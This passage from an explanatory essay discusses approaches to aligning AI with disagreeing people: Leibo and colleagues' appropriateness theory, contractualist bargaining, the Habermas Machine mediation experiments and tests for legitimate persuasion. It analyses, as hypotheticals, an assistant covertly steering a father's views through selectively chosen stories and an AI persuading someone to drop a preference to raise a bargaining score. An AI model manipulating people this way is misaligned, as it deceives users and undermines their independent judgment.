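Other researchers doubt that anyone should look for underlying agreement. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) argues that societies work despite disagreements that argument can't settle, because they have ways of resolving conflicts. In a legislature, for example, members of opposing parties can pass laws without sharing values, as long as they follow the rules of the chamber. Much of the same team developed the idea in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (2025). The image of society as a patchwork quilt comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a huge quilt rather than to seeing a deep truth more clearly.

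Leibo and colleagues reject the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom would eventually agree. They point out that some disagreements survive more education and time to think. They therefore want AI systems to take account of context and to keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. They also want communities to be able to customise the systems they use, and many overlapping authorities to share decisions about how AI behaves.

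Leibo and colleagues give Yudkowsky's proposal as an example of the axiom, which is only partly fair. He thought it quite unlikely that a single theory of morality was waiting for everyone to discover, and his system would leave options open where people's wishes diverged. But it needs agreement on something, or it would never act. The evidence of lasting disagreement comes from people under ordinary conditions, so it can't show what would happen under ideal ones. Leibo and colleagues have a better practical argument, that anyone who expects agreement will tend to treat dissenters as mistaken and may end up coercing them.

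Leibo and colleagues' approach has trouble dealing with stable injustice. They accept that a society may hold together through coercion or habit as well as through institutions that people consider legitimate. One of their examples is the US government's enforcement of school desegregation after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education*. That enforcement imposed one view on communities that rejected it, whereas letting each community keep its own norms could have preserved segregation. They want communities to respect wider limits, and they defend condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes. But the goal of managing conflict well does not determine where those limits should be.

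Letting communities customise their AI assistants could also preserve the differences between groups while reducing those within them. If a religious community's assistant reinforces the community's norms, a teenager with doubts may hear fewer alternatives than before.

### Agreeing on rules

Contractualists think that people with different values can decide what to do by working out what they would agree to under fair conditions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, apply this idea to AI. In their version, people accept an agreement freely because each expects to be better off with it, and nobody uses deception, manipulation or coercion to get it. Their example is a town that bans noise after 10 pm. If all the affected neighbours have agreed to a late New Year's Eve party, an AI system that understood the purpose of the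 ban could justify an exception. The neighbours can agree to the party without wanting the same things from it.

One way to measure the benefit of an arrangement *x*, which Levine and colleagues take from the mathematician John Nash, is to multiply everyone's gains:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x)$$

Here Δ*u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) is how much better off person *i* is under the arrangement than with no agreement. Suppose Vera wants quiet and her neighbour Luis wants to play music. Three rules would give Vera and Luis gains of 9 and 1, 7 and 3, or 5 and 5. All three sums are 10, but the products are 9, 21 and 25, so the method picks the even split. The method also avoids comparing Vera's units with Luis's, because doubling all of Vera's gains would double every product and leave the order unchanged.

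The result depends on what people could get without an agreement. If Vera could sleep at her sister's house, which is worth 3 to her, her gains fall to 6, 4 and 2. The products become 6, 12 and 10, so the rule that slightly favours her wins instead. People with good alternatives get better terms, which is realistic but not obviously fair.

The ban on manipulation matters so much because this formula would otherwise reward manipulation. If an AI system persuaded Vera to stop minding noise, she and Luis might each gain 9, and the product of their gains would rise to 81. Contractualism avoids this incentive only by excluding agreements reached through manipulation, so it needs a separate account of what counts as manipulation.

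Kazeev and Phan object that a fair procedure among people with bad values may endorse those values. A contractualist can answer part of this objection. If residents agree to keep a lower-caste family out of their street, the agreement is illegitimate because the family is also affected and gains nothing. This answer works only if someone makes sure that the family's interests are counted.

Real negotiations are slow, so Levine and colleagues want AI systems to use faster substitutes when they can, such as following a rule or simulating the negotiation. They tested four models on 240 cases, half of which called for breaking a common rule for everyone's benefit. In one kind of case, an AI agent had to decide whether to open a protected file when its owner could not be reached. Simulated bargaining gave almost perfect answers, but the researchers had used the same theory to decide which answers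 were correct. The result therefore shows that models can follow the method, not that real people would have agreed. A simulated file owner can't refuse as a real one can. If one model plays all the parties, they may also agree more easily than real people would, because models' answers tend to be similar.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine in experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

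People usually took part in groups of five and never spoke to one another. For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, they privately wrote a short opinion. A language model then wrote 16 possible group statements, and a reward model predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election and returned the winner. It repeated this to produce several statements for the group to rank. People then wrote criticisms of the group's favourite, which the system used to write revised statements, and the group voted again.

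To compare the machine with people, the researchers appointed a human mediator in each of 75 groups and offered a bonus for statements that the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training, not professionals, and this comparison left out the round of criticism.

Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured this as the gap between the percentages of members on each side. A group of five scores 20 if it splits three to two and 60 if it splits four to one, so one person joining the majority can add 40 points. The score rose by about 8 points on average, which is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share with unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In another 75 groups, people read and rated one another's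 opinions without a mediator, and their division did not change.

Tessler and colleagues then repeated the procedure with a representative sample of 200 UK residents, who met online for three weekly sessions. Agreement within groups rose again. This makes it less likely that the result came from an unusual set of volunteers, though a replication by a different team would be more convincing.

The assembly also illustrates the difference between agreement in a small group and agreement across a population. Every group discussed the same nine questions, and the researchers found some evidence that opinions shifted in a common direction on five of them, though opinions on Brexit did not change. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, which made the sample more uniform. Support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%, which brought the sample closer to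 an even split.

#### Common ground or changed views?

People can endorse a group statement without changing their minds. They may accept it as a fair account of what the group thinks, including what it still disagrees about. Participants reported no change in their own view after 60.3% of rounds, and said they had moved closer to the group after 30.1%. Yet after two thirds of rounds they said the final statement expressed their current view better than their own original text, perhaps in some cases just because they thought it was better written.

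The ratings before and after the discussions show that some people changed their position, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) also concludes. The experiment produced common ground and changed some views, although most people did not report a change. Nobody knows how long the changes lasted, because the researchers measured opinions immediately after the discussions.

It is also unclear what people had agreed on. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) describes three kinds of agreement distinguished by the political scientists Simon Niemeyer and John Dryzek: agreement on which values are legitimate, which reasons are credible and which options are open. A group could agree on all three and still split three to two on the voting age. Its members could also all take the same side for incompatible reasons.

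The groups without a mediator also saw other people's opinions, so seeing them isn't enough to explain the changes. The human mediators' winning statements led to similar convergence, so mediation itself may matter more than AI. But people who read a statement written on behalf of the group see both reasons and what others are prepared to accept. The experiment didn't separate the effects of good reasons and social pressure.

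Later critics have questioned both the voting rule and the goal. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects that the machine's rule, the Schulze method, readily overrides minorities. If three people in a group of five rank the same statement first, it wins even if the other two rank it last. Tessler and colleagues found that minorities, who made up 29% of a group on average, had 29% of the influence on the initial statements and 36% on the revised ones. But these figures are averages, and the critics want a guarantee for every discussion.

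*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas did not want deliberation to aim at consensus, so a system that optimises for consensus may work against deliberation. A different prompt may be a simple remedy, since it could make the machine highlight where people disagree, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* adds that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues accept that their procedure gives people less opportunity to form such relationships.

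### Tests for a change of mind

Contractualists have to distinguish persuading people from manipulating them, and so does anyone who wants to judge an AI mediator. Suppose a father thinks smacking is necessary, and after several months of using an assistant he no longer does. In one case, he asks about discipline, and the assistant explains the research and answers his objections until he is convinced. In the other, the developer has secretly instructed the assistant to turn parents against smacking. Whatever he asks about his children, it mentions true stories in which smacking went badly and leaves out those in which it didn't. He ends up with the same opinion in both cases, so any difference in legitimacy must come from how he reached it.

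| Proposed test | Open argument | Hidden steering |
|---|---|---|
| He endorses the change afterwards | Passes | Passes |
| His earlier self would have readily agreed with the new view | May fail | May pass |
| The change survives when he learns how it came about | Passes | May pass |
| He could have refused | Passes | Fails |
| He could go back to his old view | May fail | May pass |

The father's later endorsement can't distinguish open argument from hidden steering, because he judges the change by his new opinion, as Bob did after his conversion to conspiracy theories. Asking whether his earlier self would have agreed avoids this problem, but it can give the wrong result in both cases. If he needed months of argument to change his mind, he moved what Yudkowsky calls a medium distance, so a rule that allowed only short distances would forbid the open argument. If he already had doubts,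 his earlier self might readily agree with the new view, and the rule would then allow the hidden steering.

Transparency works better, depending on when it comes. If the father learns about the secret instruction afterwards, he may be angry and reconsider, or he may keep his new opinion. In the autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci's team, telling people about the bias afterwards did not undo its effect, so an opinion that survives disclosure may just be hard to shift. Requiring the assistant to reveal its aim from the start would rule out this kind of steering, but warning people beforehand did not protect them in those experiments either. Yudkowsky suggested that his system should not show people its reasoning at all, because they might stop working out their own philosophies.

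Requiring honesty would also help. Kazeev and Phan forbid an AI system to deceive people even for their own good. They count omissions made to win approval as dishonest, but allow the system to choose its framing and emphasis, as an honest doctor would. An assistant that tells only true stories, but selects them for their effect, falls somewhere between the dishonest omissions and the permitted framing.

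The ability to refuse separates the cases most clearly. Yudkowsky thought that when one person tries to help another, the reply "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should settle the matter. The father can say this to an open argument, but not to an influence he hasn't noticed. But the option to refuse may protect people less than it seems to. In one of the autocomplete experiments, opinions shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggested words. Refusal also protects only the person who refuses. If the father rejects the argument, his child still gets smacked. A law against smacking could protect the child and leave the father free to disagree with it.

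Reversibility is an unreliable test of legitimate agreement. Someone who has learned that smacking harms children can't easily unlearn it, whereas a father steered by an assistant's choice of stories might drift back once the stories stop. A better test is whether he can still reconsider when he meets new evidence or a good objection. He can after an open argument, but not while the assistant keeps choosing what he hears.

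These tests all apply to one person at a time. Suppose ten million parents ask the same assistant about smacking, and it gives each of them an honest argument that they are free to reject. Every change of mind could be legitimate, and parents' opinions would still become much more alike. This is progress if the argument is sound, but if it contains a mistake, all ten million have heard it and fewer people are left who might notice it. One check would be whether parents reach the same conclusion after consulting several independent advisers, but asking several AI models may not be enough if their answers are also alike.
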